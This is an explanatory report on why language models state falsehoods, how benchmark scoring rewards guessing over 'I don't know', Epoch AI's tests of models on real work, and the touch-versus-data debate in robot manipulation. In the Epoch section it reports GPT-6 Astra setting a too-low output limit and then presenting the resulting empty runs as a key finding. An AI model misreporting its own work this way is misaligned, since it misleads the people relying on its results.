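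Defining "fact" has also been a problem in the mathematical theory. In an earlier version, Kalai and Santosh Vempala count anything that the source of the training documents can contain as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out an odd consequence of this definition, which is that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a new discovery. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

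Some errors have a different cause and are easier to remove. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and correctly finds one. Better reasoning can fix a miscount, but it can't reveal a stranger's birthday, so a model has to search for the date or answer "I don't know".

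### A test that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make them because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It can reliably answer 60, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 40, it gets about 10 right and 30 wrong.

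| Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses on the 40 | Score if it says "I don't know" to the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |

When false statements aren't penalized, the model that makes 30 of them scores ten points higher than the one that makes none. Deducting one point for each false statement reverses the order.

We can work out when answering pays. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and an error costs *k* points, the expected score for answering is

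*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering is better when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of 1 the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, with a penalty of 3 only above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 only above 90%. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold instead. They propose that each test should state a confidence level *t* in its instructions and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

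"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. The paper favors changing how these tests are scored over adding new tests for hallucination, because developers care most about scores on the main leaderboards.

IBM's Watson had faced the opposite incentive. On *Jeopardy!*, a wrong answer normally loses a player as much money as a right answer would have won, so Watson was better off not answering when its confidence was low. It gave its wrong answer "Toronto" in the final round, where every player has to answer.

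This second half of the explanation has less evidence than the first. Kalai and colleagues show that the scoring rewards guessing, but they don't measure how many of the false statements in real use result from it. One piece of evidence supports them. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, and matched less well afterwards. The probabilities contained usable information about the model's uncertainty, and the later training removed some of it.

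### Learning to say "I don't know"

OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper that shows how much a model can reduce its errors by abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. The usual scoring, which counts only right answers, ranks o4-mini higher. Subtracting a point for each error gives o4-mini a score of −51 and the newer model −4.

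Models from other developers differed widely. In late 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a factual test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first because it answered the most questions correctly, but when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku did so less than 30% of the time. These results show that models can be trained to abstain, but both models have since been replaced, so the results don't measure how well current models do it.

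### Epoch AI's test on its own work

People also ask chatbots for whole pieces of work, such as a research report or an experiment, where errors are harder to spot and "I don't know" is rarely a useful reply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on such tasks, chosen from those its own staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

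In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers graded the models' work by the criteria they would use for a colleague's, with 100% meaning that they could safely hand the task over. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The researchers caution that this score doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria the models met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

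One failure resembles a hallucination on a larger scale. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low in a pilot experiment on other models that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher who saw that many empty results would suspect the settings first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, held in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may help explain why they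 revised so little. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

"None on any task" partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed from a test once a model can do them, the test will contain only failures, just as a list of unsolved problems does.

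### Has the standard moved?

Optimists can say that the old task is done and that people now ask for more. BASEBALL's developers wanted a program that could answer questions in ordinary English, and did not expect it to design an experiment or lay out a chart. How good AI looks also depends on the standard used. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, about 65% of tasks reached a 7, defined as usable without edits, but the chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%.

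If the optimists are right, scores should keep rising wherever the standard stays fixed. The Remote Labor Index is a good place to check because it measures whether a paying client would accept the work in place of a professional's. It covers freelance projects such as architecture and video, so it tests AI work in general, not question answering. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

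Sceptics can reply that unreliability is the old problem in a new form. Early programs each covered one subject and failed visibly on questions outside it. A current model can attempt questions on any subject, but it may be wrong on any of them, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. If the sceptics are right, the error rate on simple questions should level off well above a careful person's, even while scores on difficult questions keep rising, and people will have to keep checking the answers.

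The figures so far slightly favour the optimists. The BBC's fault rate and the SimpleQA error rate both fell, but each comparison has only two measurements. If Epoch's two rounds of tests are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between October and November, while OpenAI's gained none.

The two sides are also partly describing the same errors. Suppose each statement a model makes has a 3% chance of being false. Someone who asks a single factual question will usually be satisfied. A report with twenty such statements has a 46% chance of containing at least one falsehood, assuming the errors are independent. The model is equally reliable in both cases, but people now ask for twenty statements instead of one.

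Researchers in 1961 wanted computers to answer questions like "Who is pope?", so a system that gets this wrong has not fully solved question answering even by the old standard. But the remaining problem is an error rate, and researchers know at least two ways to lower it, search and better scoring. These errors are therefore poor support for the claim that current methods are stuck.

The EBU is looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Repeating the study with similar questions and the same marking would fairly test the two positions. The optimists will have the better case if major accuracy errors have fallen from 20% to something like 5%, and the sceptics will if the figure is still 15% after more than a year of much stronger models.

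## Why manipulation stayed hard: missing touch or missing data

Computers became good at answering questions once engineers trained large networks on text from the web. Robots have not become similarly good at handling objects, and roboticists have two main explanations. One is that engineers train robots mostly on video, which leaves out the sense of touch. The other is that there are far too few recordings of physical movement of any kind.

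If manipulation stayed hard because robots lack touch, a company could collect a million hours of video and still not get a dexterous robot. But if the problem was a lack of data, the decades of failure are weak evidence about current methods, because nobody had enough data to try them properly.

### Moravec's paradox

Both explanations start from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. In *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that early reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen. When researchers connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. They often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. By 1991, two desk-sized computers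 at Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine for finding and moving the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms people aren't very good at it. We overlook our skill at moving because every person and most animals share it.

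Moravec thought a lack of computing power was holding robots back. He estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second, but that a billion would be enough for a first generation of robots that could manipulate most objects. He expected these robots between about 2000 and 2010. Computers reached a billion operations per second on schedule, and by about 2016 a single high-end graphics card exceeded his figure for the brain. The robots didn't arrive, so computing power can't have been the only obstacle.

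The order of progress also doesn't fully fit the evolutionary explanation. Sight is far older than language, but computers could label photographs accurately by about 2015, well before they could hold a conversation. Evolution may explain why people can't describe how they tie a shoelace, but it doesn't explain what robots are missing.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks the missing ingredient is touch. His September 2025 essay on humanoid robots begins with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. People often credit these to "end-to-end" learning, in which a network learns to go from raw input to final output with no handwritten rules in between. Brooks points out that the input was never really raw, because engineers had already worked out how to capture and encode it:

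- **Speech.** Software cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this came from telephone engineers, who had studied how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it.
- **Images.** Software arranges the pixels in a grid, and the network's first layers look for the same patterns at every position, so a cat counts as a cat in any corner of the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of this design on studies of the brains of cats and monkeys.
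- **Text.** Software splits text into pieces, of which English needs about 50,000 different ones, and turns each piece into a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). Pieces that people use in similar ways get similar numbers.

All three encodings build on technology that records or transmits sound, images or text. Nobody has built the same technology for touch, so we can't record what a fingertip feels, send it to someone else and play it back.

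Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

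The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, according to a review of Johansson's early work, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles also measure stretch and tension. A video of a hand records none of this, so Brooks concludes that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoid robots on video of people working, are collecting the wrong data.

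He also suspects that engineers are training robots to learn the wrong thing. They usually train a network to convert the latest sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks sees more promise in university research, such as a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The wearer moves a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own, and touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), Agrawal says that for robots to work like humans, "we have to master physics", by which he means force and inertia.

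The match videos show that losing touch makes a skilled person slow and clumsy, but not that the task is impossible without it. They show only one person, and she still lit the match, though she presumably had little practice with numb fingers.

Brooks's point about encoding is also open to doubt. In 2020 Google researchers built an image network without the built-in pattern detectors that Brooks describes. After training on about 300 million pictures, it matched the best networks that had them, so a large enough dataset replaced much of the engineering.

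His argument faces a further difficulty, because he admits that the success of language models surprised him. They succeeded without any experience of the physical world, which researchers since Alan Turing had thought necessary. Experts were wrong about what experience language required, and they could also be wrong about touch. But the comparison is limited, because a fact about Mongolia can be written down, whereas a camera may not show that a match is slipping.

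Nor has touch always been missing. Ernst's mechanical hand relied on it in 1961, but such crude touch didn't produce dexterity.

### The shortage of robot data

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot foundation models, explains the paradox differently in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company compares programming a robot with telling someone how to play the violin. An expert's instructions are only a starting point, and the student still has to practise. Language models learn from what people write, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because people already know how to do it and don't know how to put it into words.

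On this view, how well machines perform a skill depends on whether people have recorded it. This fits the order of progress better than the evolutionary explanation does. Image labelling improved early because the web was full of pictures and people could easily add labels.

Physical Intelligence tested the idea by fine-tuning two models on the same household tasks, one pretrained on a wide range of robot tasks and the other a standard model of images and text. The robot-trained model succeeded in about half its attempts, while the other never completed a task and on average got 9% of the way through. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Two of its researchers also argue, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, that a lack of intelligence has held robots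 back more than their hardware.

Robot datasets are tiny compared with those used for language. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train large models. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in under a year. The robotics company Generalist had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026, according to Yuan (2026) in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*.

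Touch data is even scarcer. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 22,889 hours of video of people at work but only 100 hours of robot recordings with touch. One of the largest touch datasets, from *Spark-0* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was collected from 32 people who wore pressure-sensing gloves for a total of 1,000 hours.

| Data | Amount | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | – | 100,000 years |
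| Generalist's robot data (Yuan) | Over 500,000 hours | 57 years |
| Scale AI's robot data (IBM) | Over 100,000 hours | 11 years |
| Video of people at work (Niu and colleagues) | 22,889 hours | 2.6 years |
| People wearing touch-sensing gloves (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000 hours | 6 weeks |
| Robot recordings with touch (Niu and colleagues) | 100 hours | 4 days |

Generalist's dataset would have to grow about 1,750 times to reach Goldberg's figure. That would take nearly eleven years if it doubled every year, or about five and a half if it doubled every six months. Goldberg proposes a faster route in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). Engineers would use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell, and the robots would then collect data as they worked.

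Robots may not need to close the whole data gap. Robot models usually start from networks that have already learned from web text and pictures, so the new data doesn't have to teach them what a teapot is. People also learn to handle objects with far less data. An eighteen-year-old who can use a key has been awake for about 105,000 hours, roughly a fifth of the time in Generalist's dataset. Brooks could reply that the eighteen-year-old had a sense of touch for all of those hours. But people also learn to talk from far less than 100,000 years of material, and language models succeeded anyway by using much more data than a person does.

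There is some direct evidence that more data helps. Yuan reports that Generalist's average success rate on several simple tasks rose from 64% to 99% with the model it trained after its dataset passed 500,000 hours. The model also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

### What robots have done without touch

The best evidence against Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, the colleague whose criticisms of robot training Brooks had quoted with approval. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), Holson listed four limits of robots that learn from demonstrations: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. He then set fifteen household tasks meant to push robots past those limits, such as using a key, spreading peanut butter and peeling an orange.

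Physical Intelligence completed eleven of them within months. When Holson visited the company, he learned that its robots had no force sensors. He told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensors, and that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He also cut his minimum estimate for useful home robots from fifteen years to six.

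The reason seems to be the cameras on the robot's wrists, which are close enough to show the rubber fingers bending, the knife deflecting and the bread squashing. A network can learn to estimate force from these changes. Wrist video therefore contains some of the information that Brooks said video lacks, although video of a person's hands from a head-mounted camera contains less of it.

Holson's concession doesn't cover everything on his list. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which set a harder second round, he noted that no robot had yet hung up a dress shirt, peeled an orange without a tool, or used a key dropped into one hand without help from the other. Physical Intelligence's robot had instead picked its key up off a table. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool. In these cases the immediate obstacle was the shape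 of the hand, which neither touch sensors nor more data would change.

Teleoperation gives another reason to think that cameras are often enough. Holson points out that operators have no good standard way to feel the forces on the robot. If someone can still put a key in a lock by remote control, the camera images must contain enough information for a human brain to do it. But operators can record only the tasks they manage to complete this way, so tasks that depend on touch will be missing from both the training data and the demonstration videos.

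### Experiments that add touch

In 2026 several groups measured what touch contributes. The cleanest comparison is *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, by Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) at the Toyota Research Institute. They fitted two cheap pressure pads to a simple gripper and recorded about 200 successful demonstrations of each task. For three tasks, they trained four versions of the same network on the same demonstrations, with the wrist camera and the touch pads each switched on or off. All versions also used cameras away from the wrist. Each version then made 60 attempts.

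| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera on all three tasks, though the difference on the plug task could be due to chance. Touch raised scores by 32 to 60 percentage points without a wrist camera but by only 17 to 22 with one, which suggests that the two sensors supply some of the same information. Touch made no difference when the robot placed a rigid block that the cameras could see clearly. Yang and colleagues used one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per version. They could not explain why adding the wrist camera to touch lowered two of the scores.

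These results support Brooks's claim that touch matters, but not his claim that it needs its own carefully engineered encoding. The researchers treated each pressure reading as a small greyscale image and fed it into a network already trained on ordinary photographs.

Some information is hard to get from a picture. *TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, included objects whose weight the robots could not judge by sight. Robots without touch tended to use the same average grip for light and heavy objects, while robots with touch learned a different grip for each. More video of the same kind would not have solved this, because the pictures didn't show the difference in weight. The benefit of touch depended on the sensor, and with one sensor the robot did worse at picking and placing than with cameras alone.

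But a touch sensor is of little use without data. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a robot that averaged 70% success on five tasks with touch and 26% with vision only. On three of the tasks, the researchers varied how many human demonstrations with touch they added to a fixed set of robot demonstrations. With no human demonstrations, the robot never succeeded. With 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, it succeeded 8%, 29%, 51% and 84% of the time. Each figure comes from only about thirty attempts, but the trend is too steep to be chance, and success was still rising at 1,000 demonstrations.

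Niu and colleagues separated the effects of touch and data more directly. They tested a robot with two human-like hands on six tasks, including opening a lock and screwing in a light bulb, and gave partial credit for unfinished attempts. Without training on either human video or 100 hours of touch recordings, the robot averaged 18%. Adding the touch recordings alone raised this to 34%, the video alone to 45%, and both together to 65%. Ordinary video contributed more than the touch recordings, though there was over 200 times as much of it. The network also learned about the robot's own movements from the touch recordings, so not all of their effect came from touch. When the researchers removed touch from the full system, its score fell from 65% to 42%.

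### How to encode touch

Brooks's claim that engineers don't yet know how to handle touch data is better supported. When Niu and colleagues simply added touch readings to an existing robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence, the model's average score across twelve tasks fell from 17% to 6%. Their own design is closer to the plan Brooks had described. One part of the network drafts the next sixteen steps of a movement from camera images, and a faster part uses touch to correct the draft every four steps.

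Other groups are building tactile foundation models, which learn from large collections of touch recordings before they see a particular task. *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) compares several of them on four real tasks. Robots averaged 40% with only a camera and 54% with touch but no touch pretraining. The best pretrained touch model raised the 54% average to 67%, while the worst lowered it to 48%.

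Touch sensors also vary far more than cameras do, which makes it hard to pool recordings from different laboratories. *FTP-1* (2026) addresses this by training one model on data from 21 kinds of sensor, then fine-tuning it for two others. Large touch datasets may not always be necessary. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports 77.5% success across six tasks with 50 demonstrations per task. It uses pretrained models to interpret the touch readings but no earlier training on how to act on them.

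### Touch as a teacher

Some of the newest experiments suggest that a robot can benefit from touch in training even if it has no touch sensors when it works. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trained a "teacher" network with cameras and touch, then trained a camera-only "student" to copy how the teacher generates movements. On four real-world tasks, the student's success rate was 22.5 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary camera-only robot and within four points of the teacher's. The camera images must have contained nearly all the information needed for those tasks, but ordinary training had failed to extract it.

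Chen and colleagues tried this on a larger scale. They trained one model on their full dataset, including the 1,000 hours of glove recordings, and another on the same video with the touch readings removed. They tested both on a simulated humanoid robot that had no touch sensors. The model trained with touch succeeded 72% of the time, and the model trained without it 52%. However, a model with no pretraining at all scored 58%, so part of the gap came from harm done by the video-only pretraining. A second simulated test showed almost no difference. On a real robot with touch sensors, the scores were 52% and 44%, or 26 and 22 successes in fifty attempts each, a difference that could easily be luck.

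*TouchScale* (2026) reports a larger gain on real robots, from 22.5% to 57.5%, after extra training on 500 hours of human vision and touch data. Since the training added both, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from touch.

### What would settle it

Most of these experiments keep the amount of data fixed and add touch. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to increase the data greatly and see whether the advantage of touch disappears. They could train robots with and without touch on 200, 2,000 and 20,000 demonstrations of the plug and opaque-bag tasks, then test them on unfamiliar plugs and bags. If the camera-only robots caught up, scarce data would be the better explanation. If they levelled off at, say, 60% while the robots with touch kept improving, Brooks would be right about those tasks.

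A cheaper test would have people control the same robot, first with cameras only and then with touch feedback as well. If practised operators can't do a task by sight, more of their camera-only demonstrations won't teach a robot to do it, although reinforcement learning might find a method the operators missed.

Whether manipulation needs touch or just more data most likely varies by task. Cameras and more data may be enough for folding laundry, while finding keys in a pocket will probably need touch.

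Neither explanation strongly supports the claim that current methods can't produce dexterity. If the problem is data, those methods have had a fair test only since around 2022. Large touch datasets are newer still, so the test has barely begun if the problem is touch. The networks now learning from those datasets are the same kind that learned from text and pictures. Brooks could still be right that dexterity is a long way off, but the reason would be the time needed to build durable sensors and hands and to record enough touch data, not the sixty-five years that have already passed.

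## Robot trials of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, robots with pretrained models learned household tasks much faster than many roboticists had expected, and completed a few tasks that nobody had deliberately taught them. They still failed often. Most of the striking results come from companies that tested their own models on tasks they had chosen. Scores on shared tests were far lower, although they rose quickly in the second half of 2026.

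### From camera images to movements

π0.7, a robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence dated April 2026, has about five billion adjustable numbers (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Four billion belong to a network that started as Gemma 3, a Google model that could already read text and interpret pictures. Most of the rest belong to a smaller network, the "action expert", that produces movements.

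The training data includes recordings of people teleoperating many kinds of robot, robots' own attempts at tasks, videos of people doing chores, and text and pictures from the web. The model learns from the robot recordings to predict the next movements, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

Suppose someone asks the robot to peel vegetables:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply pictures of the present and the last few seconds. Sensors supply the positions of the joints.
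2. A planning model turns "peel vegetables" into a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the peeler".
3. An image generator can add a picture of what the cameras should see once the robot has done this. It draws a new picture at least every four seconds.
4. The action expert produces the next 50 movements, which cover one second on most of the company's robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, then gets a new set of 50 based on newer pictures.

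The fourth step is harder than it looks, because people do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will knock the cup over. π0.7 avoids this with a method called flow matching. In the usual version, training software takes a recorded movement **a**, written as a list of numbers, and blends it with a list of random numbers **ε**:

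**x** = τ**a** + (1 − τ)**ε**

Here τ is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The network takes **x**, τ and the camera images as input and is trained to output **a** − **ε**, the direction from the random numbers to the real movement. In use, it starts from random numbers alone and moves them towards a real movement in five small steps. Some starting points lead to the left of the cup and others to the right, but few lead into it.

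Ai and colleagues also label the recordings with the robot's speed, the quality of the work from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels let them use clumsy and failed attempts that other developers would throw away. In a test on folding laundry, a model trained with the labels kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings, while a model trained without them could get worse. This eases the shortage of robot data a little, because failures are easy to collect.

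### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Engineers usually fine-tune a pretrained robot on recordings of people doing one task. A robot that learns by imitation alone copies the operators' hesitations and sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes that only a robot would make.

With reinforcement learning, a robot also learns from its own practice, but one success at the end of a five-minute attempt doesn't show which of the thousands of movements helped. In 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a second network to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. A movement counted as good if it brought the robot closer to success than the network had predicted. The company then trained the robot with each movement marked good or bad, and prompted it for good ones when it was working. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures.

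Such training used to produce a separate specialist model for each task. π0.7 learned from recordings of these specialists, among other data, and performed about as well as they did at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It was faster than they were at building boxes and at the harder laundry task. One general model can therefore learn skills that several specialist models acquired through practice.

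### Holson's two lists of tasks

Benjie Holson meant the fifteen household tasks he set in September 2025 partly as a prediction. He told Scientific American that he had expected robots to do some of the easiest within a month or two, harder ones over the following six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. But he put hanging up a dress shirt three to ten years away. The first success came on schedule in October, when a robot from IHMC Robotics opened a door with a round knob and went through it in 18 seconds.

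Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December, three and a half months after the challenge. Its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The company said that this had not been a focused research project and that most of the work was collecting data. For example, it collected about eight hours of recordings for the task of turning a sock inside out.

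Holson's rules required one uncut video of a robot doing the task without human control, taking at most ten times as long as he had. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. A medal therefore shows that a robot can do a task, which is what Holson wanted to know, but not that it can do the task nearly every time, as a household would need.

Holson warned that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimated that each step towards handling such variety takes about ten times as much data.

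Holson describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". His second list, from January 2026, has fifteen harder tasks. Several need fast movement, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering in a nail, or throwing a yo-yo. Others are long or involve large objects. A robot is allowed 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet because the task took Holson so long.

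π0.7 can replace the bag in a bin, which covers only the start of one task on the second list. The robot also has to carry the full bag through a door, down steps or a ramp and through a gate, then pull the outdoor bin to the kerb. Holson's first forecasts were too pessimistic by about a year, and he now says he is less confident in his guesses. Neither list covers what Brooks predicted about robot hands, since a robot could complete all thirty tasks and still have far less dexterity than a person.

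### How much pretraining helps

Physical Intelligence's model without robot pretraining failed all of Holson's tasks. The Toyota Research Institute had tested the value of such pretraining more carefully in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers pretrained models on many tasks, fine-tuned them on one, and compared them with models trained only on that task.

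In one study, researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, they randomised the order of the models and didn't tell the testers which one was in control. The pretrained models succeeded more often than models without pretraining, coped better with changed conditions, and needed roughly a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. Results improved steadily with more pretraining data, with no sudden jump at the scales they tried. This is some evidence against the idea that robots will stay useless until their makers reach a threshold and then suddenly work.

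Chance has a large effect on results from small numbers of trials. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is 40% to 60%. Many comparisons of robot models use so few attempts per task that a ten-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The Toyota result is less dramatic than the company videos, but it supports a firmer conclusion: pretraining on varied robot data helps with new tasks, as pretraining on varied text does for language. The result does not show how far the improvement will go.

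### New combinations of skills

Fine-tuning still requires recordings of each new task, and a robot that needs hours of them for every chore will never be very general. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could perform new tasks without such recordings.

The robot could do some short tasks immediately, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones, but not longer ones. It couldn't complete the whole sequence when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, though it could follow a person who talked it through the stages, starting with "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, without needing to record any new movements, and the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with coaching.

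In the most impressive test, π0.7 transferred a skill between robots. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light robots and never on the UR5e, a larger and heavier two-armed robot. π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e with an 80% success rate. It also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper.

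Ten experienced human operators attempted the same task and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of practice with various robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Their result makes the robot's 80% look better, because part of the difficulty lay in the UR5e itself. But these were the operators' first attempts, and they would presumably have improved within hours.

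Success rates often exceeded 90% for familiar tasks and were between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that "new" is hard to define with so much data. Nobody had deliberately recorded an air fryer task on the company's robots, for example, but similar appliances appear in the human videos and in data from other laboratories. The researchers argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces. That is reasonable for a kitchen, where most new chores resemble old ones, but it applies less to tasks that need a movement the robot has never made, such as throwing a yo-yo.

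Variety in the data mattered more than quantity. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data substantially reduced performance on new short tasks, while removing a random fifth reduced it much less. The number of hours in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how close robots are to having enough data, since ten thousand hours recorded in a thousand homes may be more useful than a hundred thousand hours recorded at one workbench.

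### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026 two companies reported robots that could copy a new task after a single demonstration. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model whose memory normally holds the last 30 seconds of the robot's camera images and movements. Engineers put a recording of someone doing the task into this memory, and the model continues from the recording. The recordings last 3 to 12 seconds, and people usually make them with a pair of handheld grippers.

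After one demonstration, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Its weights did not change, so it was relying on its earlier training. Its success rate rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations). Robot models typically need tens of thousands of training steps to learn a task.

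GEN-1.5 was Generalist's third model in nine months. The company reported that GEN-0's performance improved predictably with more data and computing power, and that GEN-1 achieved success rates above 99% on some tasks after further training. GEN-1.5 is less reliable than that on new tasks but needs far less preparation. Generalist says it did not design the model's training to produce learning from one example, and that the ability appeared as pretraining continued for more than eight months.

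The robot also improvised after engineers fine-tuned it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead, it used the banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing closely similar to this use of the dustpan. The ten test tasks are less clearly new, because the data comes from homes, warehouses and factories, where tasks such as opening jars are common.

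Skild AI announced a similar model, S1, which learns from a video of a person. The company attributes this ability to training on so many tasks that the scene alone doesn't show which one to do, so the network can predict the right movements only by using the demonstration.

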